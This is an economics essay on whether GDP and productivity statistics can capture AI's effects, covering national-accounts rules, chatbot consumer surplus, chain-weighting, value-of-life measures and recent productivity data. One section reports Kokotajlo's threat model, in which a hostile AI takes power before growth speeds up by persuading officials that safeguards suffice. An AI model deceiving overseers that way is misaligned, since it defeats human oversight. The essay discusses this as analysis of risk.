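Cunningham also claims that statisticians usually infer the output of services from wages. This is largely true of government services but mostly false of services that firms sell. Where it is true, AI could double what a lawyer or teacher gets done without any effect on GDP.

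Governments don't sell most of what they provide, so statisticians have no price to use. They value it largely by what it costs to provide, including wages, supplies and the wear on buildings and equipment. If AI lets a tax office's staff process twice as many returns at the same cost, measured output doesn't change. If the office instead processes the same number of returns with half the staff, measured output falls. Measuring the output of charities and other non-profit services poses a similar problem.

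Some countries avoid this by counting operations, pupils or other outputs, particularly in health and education. Counting outputs would capture the extra tax returns. But Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI's main benefit in public services may be better results, such as more accurate diagnoses or teaching that suits each pupil, which a count of appointments or lessons would miss.

Statisticians measure services sold on the market differently. They divide the seller's revenue by a price index, and wages don't enter the calculation. Suppose an accounting firm prepares 1,000 tax returns at $1,000 each. AI lowers its costs, competition pushes the price down to $600, and the firm prepares 1,500 returns. Revenue falls from $1 million to $900,000, but the price index falls by 40 percent, so measured real output correctly rises by 50 percent, the same as the number of returns.

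Cunningham's claim is stronger where there is no good price index. Coyle and Poquiz note that some price indexes rely on the cost of inputs. If statisticians used accountants' wages to approximate the price of tax returns, and those wages rose 3 percent, the firm's real output would appear to fall by about 13 percent. An index based on hourly fees can also understate output. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and AI cuts the time for a contract from ten hours to five, the client's bill halves while the hourly rate stays the same. Statisticians using that rate would conclude that the lawyer had produced half as much.

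General government produces roughly a tenth of American GDP, so valuing its output at cost can't hide most of AI's effect on total output. The quality of price indexes for market services matters more, because those services make up much more of the economy and are where people use AI most.

### What the 2025 rules change

Countries calculate GDP according to the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international rulebook revised in 2025. The IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* summarises two changes that matter for AI. AI now has its own line within software investment, and data now counts as an asset, grouped with databases and separate from software. Statisticians value AI and data at market prices if a firm buys them and at cost if it makes them for itself.

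Counting data as an asset raises GDP because some spending once treated as a running cost becomes investment. A BEA trial, *Toward Economics Statistics On*, found that this change would have raised measured American growth by 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024, adding about 1.5 percent over the period. A companion study, *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, found that the contribution of information technology to growth would have been about a third larger.

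Corrado calls the separate line for AI "next to useless". When the drafters added it, AI software looked like a distinct product, but companies have since put AI into nearly everything. If three of an office program's 50 features use AI, it isn't clear how much of the program's price belongs in the AI line.

Valuing data is also difficult. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million collecting scans, and a new AI model makes them worth $10 million. A cost-based account still shows $1 million. Coyle and Poquiz worry that valuing data is circular, because the data's value depends on the AI it helps to build. Corrado thinks this matters little for national totals, because changes in value even out across data's many uses and a country's mix of old and new data. That is reasonable if values change gradually, but the changes won't even out if AI makes most kinds of data more valuable at once.

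The United Nations Statistical Commission stressed "conceptual uncertainties" when it endorsed the treatment of data, according to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* (2024). The new rules still exclude free chatbots and unpaid repairs from GDP.

Corrado also defends the existing system more broadly, arguing that it can record AI's effects without identifying AI. If AI lowers costs across an industry, TFP rises, as it did with earlier technologies. She cites her own work with colleagues, which attributes about half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to making and using software. That figure covers all software, so AI's part could be much smaller. Her argument is strong for firms, because statisticians observe their costs and sales, but it doesn't apply to a household that stops paying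 a repairer.

### What are free chatbots worth?

Economists can also measure the benefit to users directly, as consumer surplus. This is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay. If someone would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it free, their surplus is $30 a month.

In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP (the B stands for benefits). They estimate those benefits with choice experiments that ask people whether they would give up a product, such as Facebook or a smartphone camera, for a certain amount of money. The experiments gave people a reason to answer honestly. One way to do that is to carry out some of the deals, so that people who hold out for more than the product is worth to them risk missing a payment they would have accepted.

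Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson applied the idea to AI in a *Wall Street Journal* article in 2025. In surveys, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI regularly, and users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. As Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) reports, the calculation was

$98 × 82 million users × 12 months ≈ $97 billion a year

That was about 0.33 percent of GDP in 2024. It was about 14 times the $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States that year, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

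In a later, fuller study, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each person one random amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. They used the share who refused at each amount to estimate the average amount users would need and the median, which half of users would accept.

| Survey | Average per month | Median per month | Adult users | Total per year |
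|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |

The $98 in the newspaper article matches the July 2025 average, so the estimate for 2024 may combine 2024 users with 2025 valuations. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

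The $56 billion increase between July 2025 and March 2026 is about 0.2 percent of GDP. This is more than Acemoglu expects AI to add to productivity in a year, so leaving it out matters for the modest forecasts. But counting it would hardly move growth towards the double-digit rates in the explosive forecasts.

### How far to trust the estimates

Much of the total depends on the roughly 12 percent of respondents who refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count each of them as valuing AI at $500, which contributes roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. If they would have wanted $1,000, the average would be about $185. If they didn't take the question seriously and valued AI no more than the median user, it would be about $66. Multiplying the median by the number of users gives only $16 billion a year. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, even though it depends on the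 answers that are hardest to check.

Nobody in these surveys had to give up AI. People often answer differently when real money is involved, and those who join online survey panels may be more enthusiastic about technology than most. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the higher figure is appropriate because users already have the tools. They also note that these biases probably affect each survey similarly, so the change over time is more reliable than the level. Some of their choices, such as the $500 cap and the one-month period, could make the estimate too low. People might ask for more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month.

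Another problem is that people may value AI because others have it. A student might want $200 to give up a chatbot while classmates keep theirs, yet prefer that nobody in the class had one. The survey would still record a $200 benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out such side effects, including addiction and loss of skills.

Simply adding the surplus to GDP would count some benefits twice. Almost half of the respondents use AI for work, so part of what they would lose without it is the ability to do their jobs faster, and GDP already includes what they produce at work. Adding up surpluses for several products is also unreliable. Someone might accept $10 to give up a chatbot because they could use a search engine, or $10 to give up the search engine because they could use a chatbot, but want $200 to give up both.

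Older goods have a surplus too. A household might pay $50 a month for running water and be willing to pay thousands. If statisticians added the surplus for AI but not for water, AI would look far more important than it is. Supporters of GDP-B can reply that they want to measure changes, and that the benefit of running water changes little from year to year while AI's is growing quickly. That is a good answer for growth rates, but it doesn't justify comparing the level of AI's surplus with GDP.

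Governments also use GDP to judge how much they can tax and borrow, and they can't tax the benefit people get from a free chatbot. It therefore makes more sense to publish consumer surplus in a separate account than to add it to GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis already does this for unpaid household work. Readers could then see that GDP had fallen because people were fixing their own garage doors instead of paying for repairs, and a finance ministry could still see that its tax revenue had fallen.

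## Can real GDP grow slowly while the economy is transformed?

GDP-B and similar measures try to add what GDP leaves out, but they can't fix how real GDP weights the goods it already counts. Real GDP combines the growth of thousands of goods into one number, and goods that have become very cheap count for little. If AI made nearly everything people buy today almost free, rapid growth in the output of those goods might add little to real GDP growth.

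### How chain-weighting works

Statisticians combine computers and oranges by valuing each at its price, so they have to decide which year's prices to use. The United States used the prices of a single base year until 1996. Whelan (2000) calculated in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* that American output grew 4.5 percent in 1998 at 1995 prices, but 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Old prices exaggerate growth because, as BEA economists explained, the goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those whose prices fall.

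Chain-weighting avoids this problem. Statisticians calculate each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, then take the geometric average and link the years together. The result is close to

real GDP growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, imagines people who always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. If computer output grows 10 percent a year and orange output stays constant, chain-weighted GDP grows 5 percent every year. Measured at fixed prices, GDP growth would gradually rise towards 10 percent as oranges' share of GDP shrank towards zero.

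But spending shares don't always stay constant. Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of computing and 100 oranges, each priced at $1. Every year, computing output doubles and its price falls by three quarters, as it would if σ were 0.5. The output and price of oranges don't change.

| Year | Units of computing | Price per unit | Computing's share of spending | Chain-weighted growth | Growth at year 1 prices |
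|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1.00 | 50% | | |
| 2 | 200 | $0.25 | 33% | 34% | 50% |
| 3 | 400 | $0.06 | 20% | 22% | 67% |
| 4 | 800 | $0.016 | 11% | 13% | 80% |
| 5 | 1,600 | $0.004 | 6% | 7% | 89% |

In year 2, output rises from $200 to $300 at the old prices (50 percent) and from $125 to $150 at the new ones (20 percent). The geometric average of the two growth factors is √(1.5 × 1.2) = 1.34, or 34 percent growth. By year 5, computing output is still doubling, but GDP growth has fallen to 7 percent and is heading towards zero. This slowdown is reasonable up to a point, since people who already have plenty of computing gain little from having twice as much.

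### A breakthrough followed by slow growth

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows how growth could slow even after machines had taken over all production. In his example, people's wellbeing, or utility, depends on the amounts of two goods, y₁ and y₂:

utility = ln(y₁) + y₂

An extra unit of good 1 adds 1/y₁ to utility, so it adds less the more of good 1 people already have, while an extra unit of good 2 always adds 1.

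At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2 percent a year, so GDP does too. The breakthrough comes when y₁ reaches 1. It automates the production of good 1 and makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to make, and productivity in both rises at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year for 14 years. After t years, the economy can produce any combination for which

y₁ + y₂ = e^(0.3t)

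Another unit of good 1 would add less than 1 to utility, while another unit of good 2 would add exactly 1, so people keep y₁ at 1 and put all extra capacity into good 2. After 14 years, total output is e^4.2, or about 67 units, of which about 66 are good 2. The prices are still equal, so good 1's share of spending has fallen to about 1/67. GDP has grown 30 percent a year throughout.

Productivity in good 2 then stops improving, while productivity in good 1 starts growing 100 percent a year. Each time it doubles, giving up one unit of good 2 would buy twice as much of good 1. But people also have twice as much of good 1 by then, so each unit is worth half as much to them. The two effects cancel out, and people have no reason to change how they divide their spending. GDP growth is

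(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5%

That is slower than before the breakthrough, although machines do all the work and the output of everything people used to buy is exploding. If nobody had invented good 2, measured growth would have been far higher and people would have been worse off:

| | With good 2 | Without good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth in years 0 to 14 | 30% | 30% |
| GDP growth after year 14 | 1.5% | 100% |
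| Utility in year 14 | 66 | 4 |
| Utility in year 24 | 76 | 14 |

In Trammell's example, statisticians could record every price and quantity perfectly and would still report growth of 1.5 percent. This problem is different from the usual complaint that GDP misses the consumer surplus from new goods. Good 2 first appears at a price just high enough that nobody buys any, so at that point there is no surplus to miss.

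### Is this just Baumol's cost disease?

The economist William Baumol described a similar effect, now known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to play a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want them, concerts take a growing share of spending and pull overall growth down towards their own slow rate.

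Economists who apply this to AI are usually thinking of services that only people can provide, much like the weak links in production. One objection is that full automation would leave no such services. That objection doesn't apply to Trammell's example, in which machines make both goods.

Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's post, objected that the slowdown comes from the utility function and has little to do with automation or new goods. Suppose good 2 had always been available, and productivity had always grown 5 percent a year in good 1 and 1 percent in good 2. With the same utility function, people would buy only good 1 until they had enough, then start buying good 2. GDP growth would fall from 5 percent to 3 percent over about 70 years and eventually approach 1 percent, without any breakthrough. Riedel concluded that this is still basically Baumol's effect and that the past is a reasonable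 guide to the future, since people's wants could shift towards slow-growing goods at any time and AI gives no special reason to expect that shift.

Trammell agreed that if good 2 had merely been too expensive, his example would be the same as Baumol's, and he reworded the title to clarify the role of new goods. But he disagreed that the timing would be a coincidence. The technology that automates the old goods may also create the new ones, so faster production and a shift in spending could happen at the same time. Riedel asked what product people could never make without full automation, even with unlimited time, and could think only of contrived examples.

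Riedel is right about the mechanism, but it is unclear whether AI would change which goods improve fastest or speed up improvement in all goods equally. In the second case, GDP growth would rise. Trammell said he was arguing only that the slowdown is possible, and that he would be surprised if it outweighed the direct boost from automation.

### Why no number of horses equals a modern life

In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell describes an economy, loosely based on the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire, that produces only horses. People ride the horses, drink their milk and use their skins. Five horses are better than one, but even an unlimited number would leave a family worse off than middle-class Americans today.

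Real GDP doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles, even if people gain little from the extra goods. If five horses count as $1,000 of output, 500 count as $100,000, which is more than American GDP per person. An economy that produced only horses, at 500 per person, would therefore look richer than the United States, although hardly anyone would prefer to live there.

The banker Nathan Rothschild had enormous wealth but died of an infection in 1836, before antibiotics existed. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, asks whether people would choose to live 200 years ago with any budget they liked. If they wouldn't, no quantity of old goods can match the value of the new ones.

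Horii also shows that GDP can grow steadily even if no good's output grows exponentially. In his model, the same number of new goods appear each year. Each gets cheaper as it ages, and people gradually move their spending to newer goods. GDP grows at a constant percentage rate because much of people's spending always goes to goods new enough that their output is still growing quickly.

GDP growth can also depend on the order of events. Suppose the output of a good doubles when the good accounts for 10 percent of spending, which adds about 7 percent to GDP. Years later its output halves, when it accounts for only 1 percent of spending, which subtracts about 0.7 percent. The economy now produces exactly what it did at the start, but real GDP is about 6 percent higher. Economists can rule this out in general only by assuming that everyone has the same unchanging tastes and divides their spending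 the same way however rich they are. But poor people spend a larger share of their income on food. Trammell told Epoch AI that two histories with the same beginning and end could in principle differ by any amount in measured growth, for instance if one had the iPhone in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. This is a mathematical possibility, not an estimate of how unreliable the actual statistics are.

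### Comparing possible futures

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that GDP is a poor guide to which of several possible futures would be better. Given two possible futures for 2046, he thinks people should often hope for the one with slower growth. He accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity in most of the ways people use it. In any given year, countries with higher GDP are nearly always better places to live. Within one country, years with higher GDP tend to be better, whether the years compared are close together or a century apart.

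He illustrates this with a list of goods that an economy might invent in order. Food output grows 5 percent a year, string quartets 5/2 percent, haircuts 5/3 percent and so on. An economy that invents the first *n* goods ends up growing at 5/*n* percent a year. With four goods it grows 1.25 percent a year, compared with 5 percent for an economy that has only food, although people with four goods are better off. Even so, richer countries in this world have higher GDP than poorer ones, and booms are better than recessions, so the usual evidence that GDP tracks welfare would look as convincing there as it does in the real world.

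New goods might grow more slowly than old ones. Inventing more of them leaves fewer researchers to work on each, and firms that learn by producing will learn slowly while a good is expensive and sales are low. But Trammell acknowledges that many new goods, such as semiconductors, grow faster than old ones, such as musical performances. If AI mostly created goods like semiconductors, the same arithmetic would raise GDP growth.

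He also gives an example in which every good eventually becomes free. Anyone can already open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so in a sense the output of old stories has exploded, but readers spend their money on new books. In his model, each book becomes free in turn and spending moves to the next ones, so GDP growth stays constant even though the output of each book eventually becomes infinite.

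### What people pay to avoid dying

If GDP can't compare living standards across very different economies, economists need other evidence. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the risks people are willing to take. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking the Value of Life* gives the example of a worker who would accept $100 for an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Dividing $100 by that chance gives $10 million, the value of a statistical life (VSL).

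The VSL can rise because life gets better, so people have more to lose, or because an extra dollar matters less to them, so they give it up more easily:

VSL = value of remaining life ÷ value of an extra dollar

Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two. Suppose people are willing to save at 5 percent interest, and would discount next year's wellbeing by 1 percent out of simple impatience. An extra dollar must then be worth about 4 percent less to them next year than it is now, or they would save more or less than they do. This gives the formula

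growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + rate of impatience − interest rate

According to Trammell and Jones, the value of a statistical life (VSL) in America grew 6.0 percent a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. They assume that people discount future utility by 1 percent a year and that the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. Under these assumptions, lifetime utility grew 2.3 percent a year, a nearly sevenfold rise over the period. If they assume that the VSL rose in proportion to income, the rise is about fivefold. The conventional method, which feeds real consumption into a fixed utility function, gives only a doubling.

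This method is appealing because it requires no price index or list of goods. If antibiotics, cleaner air or a new kind of AI companion make life more worth living, people should be willing to pay more to stay alive.

But the results depend heavily on the interest rate. A difference of one percentage point, compounded over 84 years, changes the result by a factor of about 2.3. Trammell and Jones use the rate on short-term government debt plus 1 point. If the right rate were 4 points above government debt, lifetime utility would have *fallen* by more than half since 1940.

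The results for shorter periods are also hard to believe. They show lifetime utility growing 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s and 1.1 percent in the 1950s, then shrinking 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024. Taken literally, the last figure means that American lives have been getting worse for over 40 years. The decline more likely comes from the data, because the VSL figures up to 1980 come from one study with a consistent method, while the 2024 figure is the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation uses. Trammell had worried in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that extending the series this way might not teach us much.

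In *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue that estimates of the VSL differ so widely that taking their median creates an illusion of consensus. A rise in the VSL also may not mean that lives have improved. Trammell suggests that it could happen because people have stopped believing in heaven or have come to overestimate the dangers of certain jobs.

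So the method gives some reason to think that GDP understates long-run progress, but economists can't yet use it to estimate by how much. It would be even less useful during a rapid transformation, since the consistent series has only one estimate per decade.

### Could the decisive events come before growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, raises a separate objection that would apply even if GDP measured prosperity perfectly. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and argues that it could come years before GDP growth speeds up.

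Advances in AI would lead to both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might depend on different advances and follow after different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace a great many workers, and firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. Taking political power might need only one very capable system, which could be worth running even at $1 million a day. Wars can also be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

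Kokotajlo suggests that a hostile AI could win without openly seizing power, by persuading officials that existing safeguards work and that the people asking for more are paranoid. Or rival governments might keep their best systems secret, so the technology would change the balance of power without reaching the market. He also notes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth, so destruction may be easier than growth.

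Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. He argues that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and that it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. Yet world GDP growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and it has weaknesses. Disease did much of the damage in the Americas, and Europeans conquered much of Asia and Africa only later, when industrial growth was under way.

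One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating roughly 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do enough to be dangerous. This argument makes it plausible, but not probable, that the danger would come first. He acknowledges that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. He thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a considerably better indicator than GDP, and would like to see someone explore the idea.

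### The case for GDP

Despite these problems, GDP has been a good guide to how well people live. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP*, built a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality, and found that it was highly correlated with GDP per person, though some differences were large. Western Europe looked considerably closer to the United States in welfare than in GDP per person, and emerging Asia had caught up less in welfare than in GDP.

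*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also argues that measurement errors are unlikely to be large and systematic enough to hide growth of 30 percent a year, since future statistical agencies should have conditions at least as good as today's. This is a good answer to worries about free software and slow data collection, but not to Trammell, whose example contains no measurement errors.

A better answer to his two-good example is that GDP does capture the transformation. Growth falls to 1.5 percent only after 14 years at 30 percent, by which time GDP has risen 67-fold. If the boom had lasted five years, good 1 would still have had 22 percent of spending, and its later growth would have raised GDP by 22 percent a year. GDP growth can therefore slow that much in this example only after an enormous measured boom. The economy with food, string quartets and haircuts has no such boom, so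 it better illustrates a transformation that GDP never shows.

The obvious replacements are worse. Economists could value future output at today's prices, but a single good can then outweigh all the others. Riedel points out that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949. At that price, the transistors now made in a year would be worth billions of times as much as everything else the world produces. Economists could instead ask how much cheaper today's basket of goods becomes, but the answer would eventually depend almost entirely on whichever good in the basket improved most slowly.

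Trammell doubts that any single number would be enough. He suggests energy use to measure how quickly humanity is consuming its available resources, and an improved VSL method to measure how well off people are. He tentatively accepts GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world *seems* to be changing, because people may pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

He also expects GDP to register advanced AI. In his 2025 post, he thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above the 10 percent or so that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up. His 2026 essay puts the median for peak growth at about ten times today's rate. He gets there by combining a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, permanently limits GDP with a one-in-four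 chance of similarly modest growth if nothing does:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

The other half of Trammell's forecast includes growth rates millions of times higher than today's. He bases these partly on how fast a physical system can copy itself, citing the octopus, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. An octopus egg is very different from a working robot, though, and he describes his uncertainty as huge.

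The choice of measure could matter a lot for policy. Governments may need to agree on their response before a rapid change begins, and Trammell suggests laws that take effect when an economic indicator crosses a threshold. For example, a basic income might start to rise once capital's share of income passed 80 percent. If the increase instead required GDP growth of 10 percent, people could lose their jobs to machines without growth ever reaching that rate.

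## Why do productivity statistics show so little of AI so far?

American labour productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s, according to an essay by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank. AI probably explains only a little of the improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper from the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far, and that the pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects later.

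### Where AI does show up

AI's effects are easier to see in statistics on investment, output and prices. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres and chips has risen sharply, and that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. Together, these price increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

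The effects on jobs are small and mixed. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. In a Census Bureau survey described by Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 report for the Economic Innovation Group, more than 95 percent of firms said AI hadn't changed how many people they employed. The rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. (Most of the Federal Reserve analysis also dates from June, so it doesn't cover the models released since.)

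Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on whether they weight firms by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) puts the share at about 18 percent at the end of 2025, while an employment-weighted estimate is 78 percent, according to TechInformed. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms but only 27 percent of employment, so a survey that counts every firm equally mostly measures adoption at small firms.

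Even at firms that have adopted AI, many people hardly use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a national sample of workers about their tasks and called adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers use it.

With use this shallow, we should expect only a small effect on total productivity. Suppose half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, and it saves them a fifth of the time on that work. The total saving is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 percent of hours. Gulf Times reports that a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis implies a similar gain of up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. Spread over three or four years, that would be around half of the pickup in productivity growth. But this estimate assumes that people turn all the time they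 save into extra output. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of executives, measured gains were smaller than the gains the executives perceived.

### Did AI cause the pickup?

Productivity growth rose in mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before AI investment was large, which suggests that AI didn't start the rise. Syverson points out that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which fits the timing better. AI could be contributing by now.

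If AI is already raising productivity, growth should have sped up most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared the change in each industry's contribution to productivity growth after 2019 with its use of AI in 2025. He found a positive relationship, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail has low AI use and a large productivity gain, and leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though he admits he has no good statistical reason to do so.

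Other industry studies are similarly inconclusive:

- Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the pickup, and that AI adoption explains little of it.
- The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.
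- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, group industries by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady over time.
- *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the estimates change with the way the model is set up.

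AI's effect on productivity is most likely to show up in the information sector, which both makes and uses a lot of AI. But fast growth in one sector is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because something else may have changed there at the same time.

Labour productivity can also rise because firms buy more equipment or work their people and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that excludes both effects. This measure grew only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent. One year of this measure doesn't prove much, and Syverson says that TFP has followed much the same pattern as labour productivity since 2013. But Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (2026) also finds that TFP growth has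 stayed close to its historical average during the AI investment boom.

### Why a huge building boom added so little to GDP

The boom itself has raised GDP less than its size suggests because firms imported so much of the equipment. In symbols,

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. Subtracting imports doesn't mean that they make a country poorer. It removes foreign goods that the other terms have already counted. An imported server raises I and M by the same amount, so the two cancel out.

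In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the former White House economist Jason Furman (2026) applies this to the whole country. He counts the spending on data centres and their equipment that exceeds its 2015–2022 trend, and assumes that 75 percent of it went on imports. The import share is close to 90 percent for computers but about 10 percent for construction.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Change, as a share of GDP |
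|---|---|
| Investment (I) | +1.3% |
| Imports (M) | +1.0% |
| Direct effect on GDP (I − M) | +0.3% |

Furman then ran the spending through FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. In the model, builders and suppliers spend their extra income, but interest rates rise and discourage other investment, such as housing. GDP again ends up about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6 percent.

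These figures could be too high or too low. Trade data suggest that the import share may be above 75 percent, which would make the effect smaller. But Furman warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to produce small responses and may understate some effects.

The latest GDP figures show the same offset. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and the economy grew at 3.4 percent, but imports of AI-related goods held growth back.

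None of this measures whether AI makes anyone more productive. A boom in building casinos would raise GDP in the same way. Furman leaves productivity gains out of his simulation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

### Three explanations and what each predicts

AI's effect on productivity may be small, it may be delayed, or it may already be large but mismeasured. Economists had a similar argument about earlier digital technology. Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, listed versions of all three explanations and added that people may waste the gains by competing for them. For example, two law firms might use AI to send each other ever longer briefs, leaving their clients no better off.

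Steady productivity growth today is compatible with all of these, so economists have to look for other evidence.

| Main explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Small | Firms that have used AI heavily for years produce little more than similar firms, even where researchers can count the output directly |
| Late | Firms spend heavily on training and reorganisation now, and each firm's gains grow with the time since it adopted AI |
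| Mismeasured | Direct counts of output, adjusted for quality, are already growing much faster than official figures, especially where people use AI most |

The explanations can overlap. The best-known theory of delay includes a measurement error, though one that eventually reverses.

### The productivity J-curve

A company can't get much out of AI until it trains its staff and reorganises their work. This preparation is an investment, because it will help the company produce more for years. But accountants usually record it as a running cost. Statisticians count the hours employees spend redesigning the company's procedures but don't count the new procedures as output, although they would count an office built by the same employees.

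In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson called the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a company has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year. In period 1, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around AI, creating procedures worth $1 million. In period 2 they return to their old jobs, and the company makes $11 million of goods with the same 100 workers.

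| | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods produced | $10 million | $9 million | $11 million |
| New procedures, which nobody counts | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Measured productivity growth | | −10% | +22% |
| True growth in output per worker | | 0% | +10% |

Statisticians measure a 10 percent fall in productivity in period 1, when it hasn't changed, and a 22 percent rise in period 2, when it has risen by 10 percent.

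TFP is also mismeasured in period 2. The new procedures are a kind of capital, and some of the extra output comes from using them. If they contribute $200,000 a year, they account for 2 of the 10 percentage points of growth, and TFP has risen only about 8 percent. Statisticians who can't see the procedures attribute all 10 points to TFP.

Measured growth is too low only while uncounted investment is *rising* as a share of output. If the company kept ten people on redesign permanently, its measured output would stay too low, but its measured growth would soon be right. We can therefore check how much growth the J-curve could be hiding. To hide one percentage point of American productivity growth a year for three years, uncounted investment would have to rise by about 3 percent of GDP. That is around $1 trillion a year, or $6,000 for every worker. It is more than the $840 billion a year that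 Furman gives for data centres and their equipment. Hiding 0.3 points a year would take about $300 billion, which is easier to believe.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern is real. Syverson reports that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade and the cumulative error could exceed 10 percent. Goldschlag cites a study by McElheran and colleagues in which American manufacturers' labour productivity fell after they adopted AI and later improved. But the government survey behind that study has so far covered AI use only up to 2022, before chatbots spread.

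Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan think ordinary TFP growth during an investment boom fits the early part of a J-curve. I agree, but it fits equally well with AI having only a small effect. Researchers can test the J-curve theory by following individual firms and checking whether their gains arrive after they reorganise.

### Was the digital economy mismeasured?

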